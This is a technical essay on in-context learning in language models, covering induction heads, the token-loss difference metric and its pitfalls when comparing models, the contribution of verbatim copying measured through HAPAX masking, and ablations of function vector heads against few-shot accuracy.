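Aoyama and colleagues also asked what in the training data makes induction heads form. Models trained on natural text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed them, probably because such short passages rarely repeat a pair of tokens. In another comment on Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum reported that models trained on artificial data easily learned induction with a context of only four tokens. Models can apparently learn induction from very short contexts if those contexts contain enough repetition.

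The frequency and reliability of the repetition both matter. Frequency is how often a token reappears, such as a second "Mrs" after "Mrs Dursley". Reliability is how often the repeated token is followed by the same token as before. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on sequences that imitated the word pairs of web text, setting the frequency and reliability in advance.

Induction heads formed when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability was 0.9, but not when the values were swapped. Although 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases, a model that copied in the second case would be wrong nine times out of ten. Overall, the strength of the induction heads was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency.

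In fully artificial data where each token was otherwise independent of the one before, repetition alone did not give any head a high prefix-matching score, even with both values at 0.9. Other measures did show some partial copying.

Aoyama and colleagues found that reliable repetition in the training data makes induction heads more likely to form. They did not measure the token-loss difference, but their results affect how to interpret it. Repetitive test texts raise the score, so a model trained and tested on source code could score higher than one trained and tested on novels because of both its training data and its test texts. Comparing them fairly would require testing each model on both kinds of text.

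### How far the evidence extends to large models

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence separately for two claims, that induction heads produce some of the in-context learning and that they produce most of it:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
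| They contribute most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context learning" here means a fall in loss across the context. When Yin and Steinhardt later measured the effect of ablations on few-shot tasks, their results pointed to function vector heads instead of induction heads, so the grades for the induction head evidence should not be applied to few-shot learning.

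The grade of "medium" for the last claim about large models seems generous. The evidence is mainly that changes coincide across widely spaced checkpoints and that small and large models are similar. The smeared-key experiment covered only one- and two-layer models, and the full-scale models had no ablations. Removing every head in turn takes much more compute in a larger model, because there are more heads and each test takes longer. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the compute grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model a thousand times larger needs about ten thousand times as much.

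According to "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", the most compelling alternative is that other heads that build on earlier heads form during the same period of training. A small model may have room for little besides induction heads, but a large one has many more heads and could develop other combinations. Above some size, these could together account for more of the rise in in-context learning than induction heads do. The score would still jump at the same time, and induction heads would still form, so none of the measurements on the full-scale models would distinguish this explanation from one based on induction heads.

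Examples from the 13-billion-parameter model make it more plausible that induction heads produce much of the fall in loss in that model. One head that passed the copying tests also helped with translation. Another handled lists in which each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for that combination. When the model had to predict the number, the head gave about 65% of its attention to the right places in earlier lines with the same combination, even though the words differed. Induction heads may therefore lower the loss by doing more than repeating text. But a few chosen examples don't show how much of the fall they produce.

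Later ablations used somewhat larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. It may have had another way to use the context, or the selection test may have missed some of its induction heads. Because the sequences were artificial, the result doesn't show how much of the token-loss difference on ordinary text would remain without induction heads.

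Researchers also cannot infer how much induction heads contribute to a model's in-context learning from how strong those heads look. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that, among models of up to 1 billion parameters, strong scores on induction tests did not reliably identify the models that depended most on those heads.

The evidence is also weaker for the end of training than for the rise. In the large models, the window covers perhaps the first 1% to 2% of training, and the score stays near 0.4 nats afterwards. But the loss at position 50 keeps falling, so the loss at position 500 must fall by the same amount for the score to stay constant. The later reductions are probably harder, and Olsson and colleagues suggest they may come from additional mechanisms. A large model could therefore have the same score at the end of training as it had just after the rise, but with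 a different set of mechanisms producing it.

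## How to compare models and training checkpoints

Olsson and colleagues found that, after the abrupt rise early in training, the token-loss difference stayed near 0.4 nats in every model they trained with more than one layer, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. By this measure, a two-layer model is as good at in-context learning as a model hundreds of times larger. But the larger models predicted tokens better at every position, and Brown and colleagues had found that larger models gain more from worked examples. Anyone who wants to rank models by this score therefore first needs to explain why it stays constant.

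### Where larger models gain their advantage

Most of the gap in loss between large and small models opens up within the first ten tokens. After that, the loss curves run almost parallel, so subtracting the loss at position 500 from the loss at position 50 gives nearly the same result for each. The following figures are invented, but they have this pattern:

| Token | Small model (nats) | Large model (nats) | Gap |
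|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 10th | 4.1 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| 50th | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 500th | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Both models score 0.4 if the early position is the 50th token. The large model scores higher if the early position is the 10th token (1.2 versus 1.1) or the first (5.1 versus 4.5).

The early gap between large and small models is not purely a difference in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models get a lot of information from the first few tokens, perhaps partly because they know more about the world and need less from the context. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss improved steadily with model size on every token they examined except the first, which has no context before it. The advantage therefore depends on having some context, but models usually need context to recall stored knowledge too. After "The capital of Burkina Faso is", a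 model needs both the preceding words and a fact from its training to predict "Ouagadougou". A score that measures the fall in loss from the first token would count the whole improvement as in-context learning.

The puzzle remains at other positions, as long as the early one is not among the first few tokens. For some of the other starting positions that Olsson and colleagues tried, the small models scored a little higher than the large ones. Around position 100, the small models' loss was falling slightly faster than the large models'. Olsson and colleagues think the small models were making easy gains that the large ones had already made.

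*SMELT* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative subnetworks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The paper grouped documents by length and measured how much the loss fell when a standard model had more parameters active per token. The loss fell 0.98 times as much on documents of more than 256 tokens as on shorter ones. This is consistent with extra parameters lowering the whole curve by about the same amount after the first few tokens. The evidence is indirect because the paper averaged the loss over whole documents, and long documents may differ from short ones in more than length.

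### Whether an equal fall is harder from a lower loss

Olsson and colleagues also argue that a fall of 0.4 nats is a greater achievement for a large model, because it starts from a lower loss. In the table, the small model's loss falls by 12% between the 50th and 500th tokens, and the large model's falls by 14%. The difference is larger if some of the loss is unavoidable. For example, if no predictor could get below 1.8 nats, the same fall would be 25% of the small model's avoidable loss and 40% of the large model's.

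This helps to reconcile the constant score with a result from Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted a power law to the loss curve and found larger exponents for larger models. If loss is proportional to n^−γ at position n, then

γ = log₁₀(L(50) / L(500))

because position 500 is ten times as far into the text as position 50. The invented figures give γ = 0.054 for the small model and 0.067 for the large one. The same two curves therefore show equal in-context learning by subtraction and more in the larger model by exponent.

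Neither measure is simply right. An equal fall in loss raises the typical probability of the right token by the same factor whatever the starting loss, so in that sense the two models benefit equally. The argument about difficulty depends on how much loss remains to be removed, which nobody knows for ordinary text, and it doesn't explain why the falls are so nearly equal. Olsson and colleagues say only that the argument makes the result "strange" rather than "shocking".

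### How worse predictions can raise the score

In an earlier example, model B scored 0.5 and model A scored 0.4, but B's loss was 0.3 nats higher at position 50 and 0.2 nats higher at position 500. A is the better choice even for someone who only cares about predictions late in the context.

The gap between two scores always splits into two gaps in loss:

score of B − score of A = [L_B(50) − L_A(50)] − [L_B(500) − L_A(500)]

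B leads by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 nats because it is further behind at position 50 than at position 500. B may be better at using context, which partly makes up for weaker knowledge, or it may just have more easy gains left to make, and the score is the same in both cases.

The same arithmetic explains why removing most of the attention heads that were not induction heads raised the score in Olsson and colleagues' small models. Suppose the intact model gives the token "York" after "New" a probability of 0.5 early in a text, from general knowledge of English, and 0.8 later on, when "New York" has already appeared. The loss falls from 0.69 nats to 0.22, a difference of 0.47. If a head that helps with common phrases is removed, the early probability might drop to 0.1, but the later one only to 0.7, because the model can still copy the earlier "New York". The loss then falls from 2.30 nats to 0.36,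 a difference of 1.95. The score on this token is now about four times as high, even though the model predicts the token worse in both places.

Compressing, pruning or retraining a model could raise its score in the same way.

### Grown and looped models

A real comparison of this kind appears in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. Kapl and colleagues trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order:

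- The standard model has 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters.
- The grown model starts with four layers. At intervals during training, it gains a copy of its middle four layers, until it has 36. The copies then train independently.
- The looped model has 28 layers and about 2.45 billion parameters. It runs its middle eight layers twice, so each token still passes through 36 layers.

The grown and looped models both had a larger token-loss difference than the standard model. They also predicted early tokens worse, with the biggest gap in the first eight. The looped model's loss stayed higher than the standard model's to the end of the 4,096-token context, so it is a real example of model B.

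The grown model's loss matched the standard model's at around position 1,000 and was lower from there on. At position 500 it was still slightly higher, so if we compare only the usual two positions, the grown model also looks like model B, even though it makes better predictions later. The grown model also had the lower average loss over the whole context, but about three-quarters of the positions in that average come after the crossover. Over the first 1,000 tokens, the standard model would have had the lower average.

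Kapl and colleagues report the early and late losses separately, and also plot each model's loss relative to the standard model's across the context, which makes the crossover visible. They conclude that growing and looping favour learning from context, and support this with few-shot tests. One is GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with up to eight worked examples in the prompt. The table compares each model with the standard one. The last two columns give accuracy with five examples in the prompt, averaged over nine multiple-choice tests and over MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects.

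| Model | Loss relative to standard | GSM8K relative to standard | Nine tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | 61.3% | 39.2% |
| Grown | Higher early, lower after about 1,000 tokens | Higher; lead grows to about 7 points at eight examples | 62.9% | 39.3% |
| Looped | Higher throughout | Higher; lead almost gone at eight examples | 60.5% | 38.3% |

The grown model's results fit the conclusion well, because its lead on GSM8K widened with more examples in the prompt. The looped model's results fit less well. It was ahead even with no examples, and the standard model nearly caught up as examples were added, whereas one would expect a model that learns more from examples to extend its lead. The looped model was also slightly worse than the standard model on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

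Two experiments with small models provide cleaner support. In the first, the models predicted strings from artificial languages they had never encountered, so stored knowledge of those languages could not help. The grown and looped models predicted the next symbol better than a standard model, although the looped one was twice as wide as the others. In the second, models learned labels for handwritten characters and could either memorise the labels or find them among examples in the context. The grown and looped models kept more of their ability to use the examples than a standard model of the same depth, but memorised fewer labels. This matches the loss curves, where the grown and looped models do worse with little context but improve more as context is added.

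### Comparing checkpoints

The score can also mislead when a researcher compares checkpoints of one model. In Kapl and colleagues' models, the score declined after the early jump, whereas in Olsson and colleagues' models it had stayed level. It declined because predictions improved more at early positions than at late ones. Accuracy on few-shot tasks rose over the same period, but someone who tracked only the score would have concluded that the models were getting worse at using context.

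The two studies used different texts, tokenizers and architectures, so it isn't clear why one found a flat score and the other a falling one. The order in which models learn may explain part of the difference. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model picks up short-range patterns first and longer-range ones later. The score should rise while the model is improving fastest at long-range patterns, and fall if later training mostly adds knowledge that helps prediction from the first few tokens onward.

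A single checkpoint can also be unrepresentative. One grown model with 1.7 billion parameters scored −0.72 nats after a growth step, before any further training. Its loss was far higher at position 500 than at position 50 because the newly copied layers had not yet adapted to their place in the model. Kapl and colleagues mark such checkpoints separately on their graphs.

### The length of the training context

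The context length a model was trained with also affects the early part of its curve. In the extreme case, Kaplan and colleagues' models trained on eight-token contexts beat much larger models on the first few tokens.

A high early loss can therefore be a side effect of handling long contexts rather than a sign of a weak model, and it raises any score measured from near the start of the context. The effect is probably much smaller at position 50 than over the first eight tokens, but it can't be measured there with a model whose context is only eight tokens long.

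In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) studied a similar trade-off at more realistic context lengths. They trained models with 20 to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from long books, changing only the length of the training context, from 512 to about 32,000 tokens. Loss on a set of language-modelling tests fell as the training context grew to about 8,000 tokens, then rose. Accuracy on questions that rely on stored knowledge peaked at about 2,000 tokens. The pattern held at all four model sizes, with three to five training runs for each configuration.

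Uzunoglu and colleagues' explanation is that storing a fact in the weights helps a model less if the context often supplies that fact. They did not measure loss by position, so the effect on the token-loss difference is a guess. But if a longer training context weakens stored knowledge, the loss at position 50 should rise more than the loss at position 500, which would raise the score. Two models with the same architecture and number of training tokens could then score differently only because their training contexts differed in length.

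Comparing architectures at several training context lengths is better than using only one. *Forgetting Transformer* plots whole loss curves for its modified transformer and a standard one at three model sizes. The modified model's advantage was larger with longer training contexts and smaller in larger models. The larger models also trained on more tokens, so their size may not be why the advantage shrank. The paper tuned learning rates for the standard transformer at one context length and reused them in the other runs, which may have put the modified model at a disadvantage.

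### One training run per model

Kapl and colleagues trained each language model only once, so the error bars on their GSM8K results cover the choice of worked examples but not chance differences between training runs. The artificial-language and handwriting experiments have at least four runs per model, which is another reason to give them weight.

Estimates of the variation between runs differ a lot. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that overall loss varies by roughly 0.02 nats between random seeds, and by about 0.05 in tests on a model with 3 million parameters. They advised averaging several runs before trusting smaller differences. In *LoopTitan*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained nine mixture-of-experts models three times each. With AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, the standard deviation between runs was 0.00131 bits per byte. At four bytes per token, that is about 0.004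 nats per token, so a gap between two single runs must exceed about 0.01 nats per token to be more than twice its standard error.

These figures are for the average loss, and the token-loss difference could vary less or more between runs. If one run is better than another by the same amount at every position, the advantage cancels in the subtraction, but a difference mainly on early tokens does not. Measuring the variation requires training the same model several times and computing the score for each run. Until someone does this, a gap of a few hundredths of a nat between two models is weak evidence that their designs differ in how well they use context.

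*SMELT* also shows how easily a comparison can credit the wrong feature. Its looped models improved on standard models with the same parameter count and compute, and the improvement was about 1.5 times as large on long documents as on short ones. Their lead on few-shot tasks grew from 0.9 percentage points with no examples to 1.9 with one, and stayed there up to eight. But the looped models were also deeper and narrower than the standard ones. The paper therefore included a control with the same shape and the same number of layer computations as the looped model, but with separate parameters for every layer. The two performed about equally well, and which was slightly better varied between sets of runs, so most of the improvement in average loss came from the shape.

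They did not break the loss down by position, so the extra gain on long documents might still come from looping. The three models of Kapl and colleagues avoid this problem because they have the same width and run each token through the same number of layers. But the looped model has fewer parameters, which could explain its higher loss on early tokens even if it has no special tendency to use context.

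### What to report

A comparison of models or checkpoints should include:

- **The whole loss curve**, starting at the first token and with position on a logarithmic scale, so that a crossover like the grown model's is visible.
- **The early and late losses** behind each score, which show whether a higher score comes from better late predictions or worse early ones.
- **Paired differences** between models on the same documents, with their standard errors. The variation between training runs should be reported separately if there is more than one run.
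- **Scores from several early positions**, such as 10, 50 and 100. If the ranking of the models depends on the starting position, no single score can settle which of them gains more from context.

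## How much of the decrease comes from verbatim copying

Olsson and colleagues found two changes in a model's predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* during the abrupt rise in the token-loss difference. The last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that appears several times, became much easier to predict, and "Potter" became harder to predict after two instances of "Mrs Dursley". One would expect both changes from a model that copies what followed the same token earlier in the text.

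One paragraph can't show how much of the score comes from copying across thousands of documents. That share depends on how many tokens a model could copy at each position and how much copying lowers the loss on them.

### How a changing mix of tokens lowers the loss

A token is copyable if it and the token before it have already appeared as a pair in the same context. If "Mrs Dursley" appears twice, for example, only the second "Dursley" is copyable. A longer context contains more pairs, so more of the tokens that follow it are copyable. Aoyama and colleagues found this increase when they counted repeated pairs in web text.

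The increase can lower the mean loss by itself. Suppose copyable tokens cost a model 1.0 nat each and all other tokens 3.4, and that the copyable share rises from 15% at position 50 to 30% at position 500. The mean losses are then

L(50) = 0.15 × 1.0 + 0.85 × 3.4 = 3.04 nats

L(500) = 0.30 × 1.0 + 0.70 × 3.4 = 2.68 nats

The score is 0.36 nats, close to the 0.4 that Olsson and colleagues measured, although neither kind of token became easier to predict. The decrease is a composition effect. The model is using its context, and it has more chances to copy at position 500 than at position 50, but it copies no better.

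In real data the losses on each kind of token change too. Write s for the copyable share, C for the mean loss on copyable tokens and U for the mean loss on the rest, with a bar for the average of the values at positions 50 and 500. The token-loss difference is exactly the sum of three parts:

mix effect = [s(500) − s(50)] × (Ū − C̄)

gain on copyable tokens = s̄ × [C(50) − C(500)]

gain on uncopyable tokens = (1 − s̄) × [U(50) − U(500)]

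Even a model that never copies can have a mix effect, so the mix effect can't be treated as the contribution of copying. For example, suppose a model uses only the previous token. Half of all tokens complete common pairs, such as "of the", and the model's loss on them is 1.5 nats. The other half complete rare pairs, and its loss on those is 4.5 nats. Its mean loss is 3.0 nats at every position, so its score is zero. If 30% of the common completions are copyable at position 50 and 60% at position 500, and none of the rare ones are, the copyable share again rises from 15% to 30%. Because more of the easy tokens are now in the copyable group, the mean loss on the uncopyable group rises from 3.26 to 3.64 nats. The mix effect is 0.29 nats and the gain on uncopyable tokens is −0.29.

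Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, reduced this problem by leaving out common pairs. They counted a token as copyable only if the pair it formed with the previous token had appeared earlier in the context and no more than 1,250 times in the training data. Only 6.4% of tokens in the Pile met both conditions. A transformer with 125 million parameters had a loss of 0.77 nats on these tokens and 2.52 on the rest. A model of similar size that combines earlier tokens using fixed weights instead of attention had losses of 3.24 and 2.80, so these tokens are harder than average for a model that copies badly.

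We can roughly estimate how much copying rare pairs contributes to the score. The transformer's advantage over the model without attention was 2.47 nats on copyable tokens and 0.28 on the rest, so copying might account for about 2.2 nats per copyable token, or 0.14 nats averaged over all tokens. If copyable tokens were almost absent at position 50 and had reached their average share by position 500, they would account for about a third of a 0.4-nat score. This estimate is too low if the model without attention can copy a little, and too high if the share of copyable tokens at position 500 is still below average. Repeated common pairs would also contribute.

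Small transformers copy nearly as well as larger ones. On the copyable tokens, Arora and colleagues measured a loss of about 0.88 nats for a transformer with 70 million parameters and 0.69 nats for one with 360 million. If copying accounts for much of the token-loss difference, this similarity may help explain why Olsson and colleagues found almost the same score in models of very different sizes.

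### Training a model without rewarding copying

Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile. They trained one normally and left copyable tokens out of the training loss for the other. They named this method HAPAX after *hapax legomenon*, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

In the sentence "Mrs Dursley said that Mrs Dursley said nothing", with each word treated as one token, the second "Dursley" and the second "said" complete pairs that have already appeared, so the rule masks them, leaving them out of the training loss. The second "Mrs" and "nothing" still count, because each completes a pair that hasn't appeared before. The model still receives the whole sentence as context. The rule masked 31.7% of the training tokens.

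To check that the masking suppressed copying, Şahin and colleagues gave the HAPAX model and the ordinary model strings of 25 random tokens, each string repeated once. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on the repeated tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. They also trained a control model for 5,000 steps, masking the same number of tokens but choosing them at random. At that point the control had an accuracy of 93.5%, the ordinary model 93.7% and the HAPAX model 13.3%. The HAPAX model therefore copied less because of which tokens were masked, not because it had fewer tokens to learn from.

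They had first tried to suppress copying by penalising the attention pattern of induction heads. When they computed the penalty on the training text, prefix-matching scores fell, but the models learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position and kept copying. A low prefix-matching score is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot copy.

The two models' token-loss differences diverged early in training. In two extra pairs of runs with different random seeds, the ordinary model's difference peaked at 0.45 nats after 1,600 steps (about 3.4 billion tokens) and then stayed near 0.42. The masked model's difference was close to zero until step 1,800, then became negative and kept falling. The main runs had the same pattern.

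Şahin and colleagues then recomputed the score using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token was copyable. The ordinary model now improved gradually, without the jump. The masked model scored slightly higher than the ordinary one, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the jump itself comes from copying, because it vanishes both when training doesn't reward copying and when the test leaves out copyable tokens.

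### Why the masked model's score is negative

Losing the ability to copy should not, by itself, push the score below zero, because a model can use its context in other ways. The masked model also learned to avoid repetition, because its training loss excluded every token that completed a pair from earlier in the context. After the second "said" in the example, the loss counts if the next word is "nothing" but not if it is "that" again. Any probability the model gives to "that" leaves less for the words that count, so the best strategy is to give it none.

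Several measurements fit this explanation. During training, the masked model became worse at continuing repeated passages of Wikipedia text. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token to be copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

The loss on validation text gives an estimate of how strongly the masked model avoids repetition. After 5,000 steps, the loss was 3.76 nats for the masked model and 2.67 for the ordinary one. If the masked model did no worse on uncopyable tokens, the whole gap of 1.09 nats comes from copyable ones. If those make up 31.7% of the validation text too, the masked model's loss on them was at least 3.4 nats higher on average. Merely being unable to copy would probably raise the loss much less, because many of these tokens complete common pairs like "of the", which a model can predict without copying.

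This penalty also grows with position. If the copyable share of tokens rises from 15% to 30%, an extra loss of 3.4 nats on each copyable token lowers the score by 0.51 nats, from 0.42 to −0.09. Subtracting the masked model's score from the ordinary model's would therefore overstate how much copying contributes to the ordinary score.

Avoiding repetition could also explain the masked model's slight lead on uncopyable tokens. At "nothing", an ordinary model must reserve some probability for "that" in case the phrase repeats. If it reserves 30%, its loss on any other word is higher by −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats. The masked model doesn't need to reserve this probability. A longer context lets it rule out more continuations, so its advantage can grow with position even if it is no better at using the context in other ways.

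### Computing a copy-filtered score

Anyone can apply the same filter to an existing model, because deciding which tokens are copyable requires only the text and the tokenizer.

1. Compute the loss on every token, as for the ordinary score.
2. Mark a token as copyable if it and the token before it appeared as a pair earlier in the same document.
3. For positions 40 to 60 and again for 490 to 510, compute the copyable share and the mean loss on each kind of token.
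4. Subtract the late uncopyable loss from the early one. The result is the copy-filtered token-loss difference.
5. Report it with the ordinary score, the two shares and the four mean losses, so that readers can work out the mix effect.

Şahin and colleagues used single positions and kept a document only if the tokens at both positions were uncopyable. If 15% of tokens at one position and 30% at the other were copyable, independently of each other, this would discard about 40% of the documents and raise the standard error by about 30%. Using windows of positions loses less data because a document with some copyable tokens can still contribute the rest.

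The filtered score tends to understate how much the context helps, because a token that still completes a new pair after 500 tokens is usually rarer and harder to predict than one that does so after 50. The imaginary model that uses only the previous token would have a filtered score of −0.38 nats, even though it predicts equally well throughout the context.

Holding the target tokens fixed, as in the earlier check on text position, avoids this problem. The measure is then the loss on the uncopyable tokens in the late window with only the last 50 tokens of context, minus the loss on the same tokens with the full context. The difference would be zero for the imaginary model.

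The filter has another bias because it sorts tokens by what actually came next, which the model can't use when predicting. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" earlier and is now followed by "Potter", then "Potter" counts as uncopyable, and the probability the model gave to "Dursley" raises its loss. Copying therefore tends to lower the loss on copyable tokens and raise it on uncopyable ones.

These costs can be removed. At each uncopyable token, let q be the probability the model gave to the right token and Q the total it gave to all tokens that had followed the current token earlier in the document. The corrected loss is

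−ln [q / (1 − Q)]

This is the loss the model would have if its prediction were conditioned on the next pair being new. It allows a fairer comparison between an ordinary model and one trained with HAPAX, which has learned to predict as if the next pair will be new.

Researchers can also adapt the definition of a copyable pair to their question. Arora and colleagues' frequency limit excludes pairs that a model probably knows from training. *Just read twice* (2024), a study of models without full attention, uses a similar limit and in one test also requires the two occurrences of a pair to be at least 1,024 tokens apart. For the token-loss difference, a minimum distance of 50 tokens would select pairs that a model could copy only because it had the longer context.

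None of these filters removes inexact copying. "National" with a space before it and "National" without one are different tokens, so a model can copy the word without repeating a pair of tokens. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) separated words that recur as the same tokens from words that recur as different ones. It found a much lower loss on a word that had already appeared as the same tokens than on a word's first appearance. Separating repeated words this way would show whether a model also benefits when the spelling is the same but the tokens differ.

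Şahin and colleagues tried a stricter filter, which treats two tokens as matching if the model represents them with similar vectors. It masked 52.5% of the training tokens and reduced accuracy on repeated random strings by 89%. During training, the resulting model's score still rose on the tokens that passed the filter. But the filter catches only similar individual tokens, so a model could still reuse a paraphrase or translate a phrase from earlier in the text. A positive filtered score therefore shows that the model does more than copy exact pairs, but not that it has learned a new mapping.

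### Copying that improves after the score levels off

The token-loss difference can also miss improvements in copying. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. Their test prompt contained 50 random sequences, averaging 18 tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them. The model had to produce the next six tokens of that sequence.

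The token-loss difference levelled off at 0.5 nats after about 1.85 billion training tokens, and the training curve flattened after 5 billion. But accuracy on the copying test was still low at 10 billion tokens and rose sharply only at around 15 billion. Lv and colleagues compare this with "grokking", in which a model suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data.

The surge may look more sudden than the underlying change because an answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors were independent, a model with 70% accuracy on each token would get six tokens in a row right 12% of the time, and a model with 95% accuracy would do so 74% of the time.

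Lv and colleagues infer that copying on ordinary text had stopped improving by the time the score levelled off, and that later reductions in loss came from other abilities. This is plausible, since a repeated surname is much easier to copy than one random string among 50. But a level score shows only that the losses at the two positions were falling by the same amount. Measuring the loss separately on copyable and uncopyable tokens at each checkpoint would test the inference.

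### Tasks that copying cannot solve

If the masked model had lost in-context learning in general, it should also fail to infer a task from examples. Şahin and colleagues tested this with 34 "abstractive" tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of picking it out of the query. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". Each prompt in the test had five worked examples.

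Some tasks have only a few possible labels, so the right answer may still appear in the prompt as the label of one of the examples. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which no example shared the query's answer. The table gives mean accuracy in both versions.

| Tasks | Ordinary | Masked | Ordinary, answer kept out | Masked, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
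| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Longer questions and passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

In the standard version, the masked model was better on 13 of the 22 tasks with a statistically significant difference. With the answer kept out, it was better on 26 of 28. In that version, its accuracy began to rise at about the same point in training as the ordinary model's, so learning to copy later or less well did not delay the rise.

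Keeping the query's correct label out of the examples removes the unfair advantage of copying, but it gives one to models that avoid repetition. In the sentiment task, a review's label is either "positive" or "negative", so all five examples must then have the wrong label for the query. When the correct label was kept out, the masked model's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 36.8%, while the ordinary model's fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. These figures reflect the two models' tendency to repeat labels more than their ability to judge sentiment.

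The tasks on word forms and translation are better evidence, because the answers seldom recur and keeping them out changes almost nothing. All eight significant differences in these two groups favoured the masked model. For example, it formed the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, against 55.3% for the ordinary model. Avoiding repetition may have helped the masked model by stopping it from copying wrong answers from the examples, but that could not have given it the right answer.

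The masked model did much worse on tasks that do require picking an answer out of the query. When asked for the first of three listed items, it succeeded 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

The results were similar in a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters. On the abstractive tasks, the masked model averaged 25.2% and the ordinary one 23.0%. When the answer was kept out, the averages were 30.3% and 18.4%. Function vector heads still formed in the 1-billion-parameter masked model, and its accuracy on these tasks depended on them. Neither size of model did well on the harder tasks, so it is unclear whether larger models could also develop more demanding kinds of few-shot learning with so little training in copying.

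## Whether the token-loss difference predicts few-shot accuracy

The HAPAX model had a negative token-loss difference, but it did about as well as an ordinary model on few-shot tasks that copying cannot solve. This is a reason not to rely on the token-loss difference to predict few-shot accuracy. But the HAPAX model had learned to avoid repetition, which lowered the difference for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary models.

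Researchers have looked for a link between the token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy in ordinary models by removing attention heads to see whether the same heads support both measures, and by checking whether the measures rise and fall together across models and checkpoints. The two methods could give different results, because the measures can depend on different heads and still improve together during training.

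### Removing induction heads and function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads in 12 models: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They ranked each model's heads by induction score and by function vector score, then ablated between 1% and 20% of all heads, starting from the top of one ranking. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average, so later layers still received a typical input. For comparison, they ablated heads at random.

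They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts per task and ten worked examples per prompt. They had not used any of these tasks to select the function vector heads. They measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts from the Pile.

At first, removing function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy the most. Removing induction heads lowered it more than removing random heads did, and the effects of removing function vector heads and induction heads converged as more heads were removed. But the damage from removing induction heads might come from removing function vector heads along with them. Few heads score in the top 2% for both roles, yet in most models the function vector heads rank at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. In a model with 1,024 heads, a head at the 93rd percentile is about 70th from the top, so removing the top 10% of induction heads would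 remove it too.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, but kept the top 2% of function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa.

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector heads, keeping the top induction heads | Falls substantially | Falls less than with induction heads in models above 345 million parameters |
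| Induction heads, keeping the top function vector heads | Falls about as much as with random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Falls more than with function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters |

Both results depend on model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy, and the gap between them widened in larger models. For the token-loss difference, the gap narrowed instead. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head changed the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads did. This seems to conflict with the strong effects that Olsson and colleagues found in even smaller models. However, they removed one head at a time while holding the other heads' attention fixed, and their clearest results came from models without MLPs.

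Yin and Steinhardt concluded that the two measures capture different things, so they proposed the name "token-loss difference". They believe the choice of measure is the main reason their results seem to contradict earlier work on induction heads.

The few-shot comparison is somewhat uneven. Function vector heads were chosen for their effect on few-shot answers, but induction heads only for where they attend, so one would expect function vector heads to matter more for few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. The exclusions also leave in place any head that is good at both jobs. The experiment therefore shows that larger models can do without most of their induction heads if they keep their best function vector heads, but not that induction contributes nothing within those heads.

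### Why function vector heads have less effect on the score

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl and colleagues repeated these ablations on their standard, grown and looped models. They measured few-shot performance by F1, which gives partial credit when some of the words in an answer are right. In all three of their largest models, removing function vector heads again hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more.

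They also measured how much each ablation raised the loss at each position, with 9% of heads removed. Early in the context, after the first few tokens, removing function vector heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads. Later in the context, the effect of removing function vector heads stayed roughly level, while the effect of removing induction heads kept growing.

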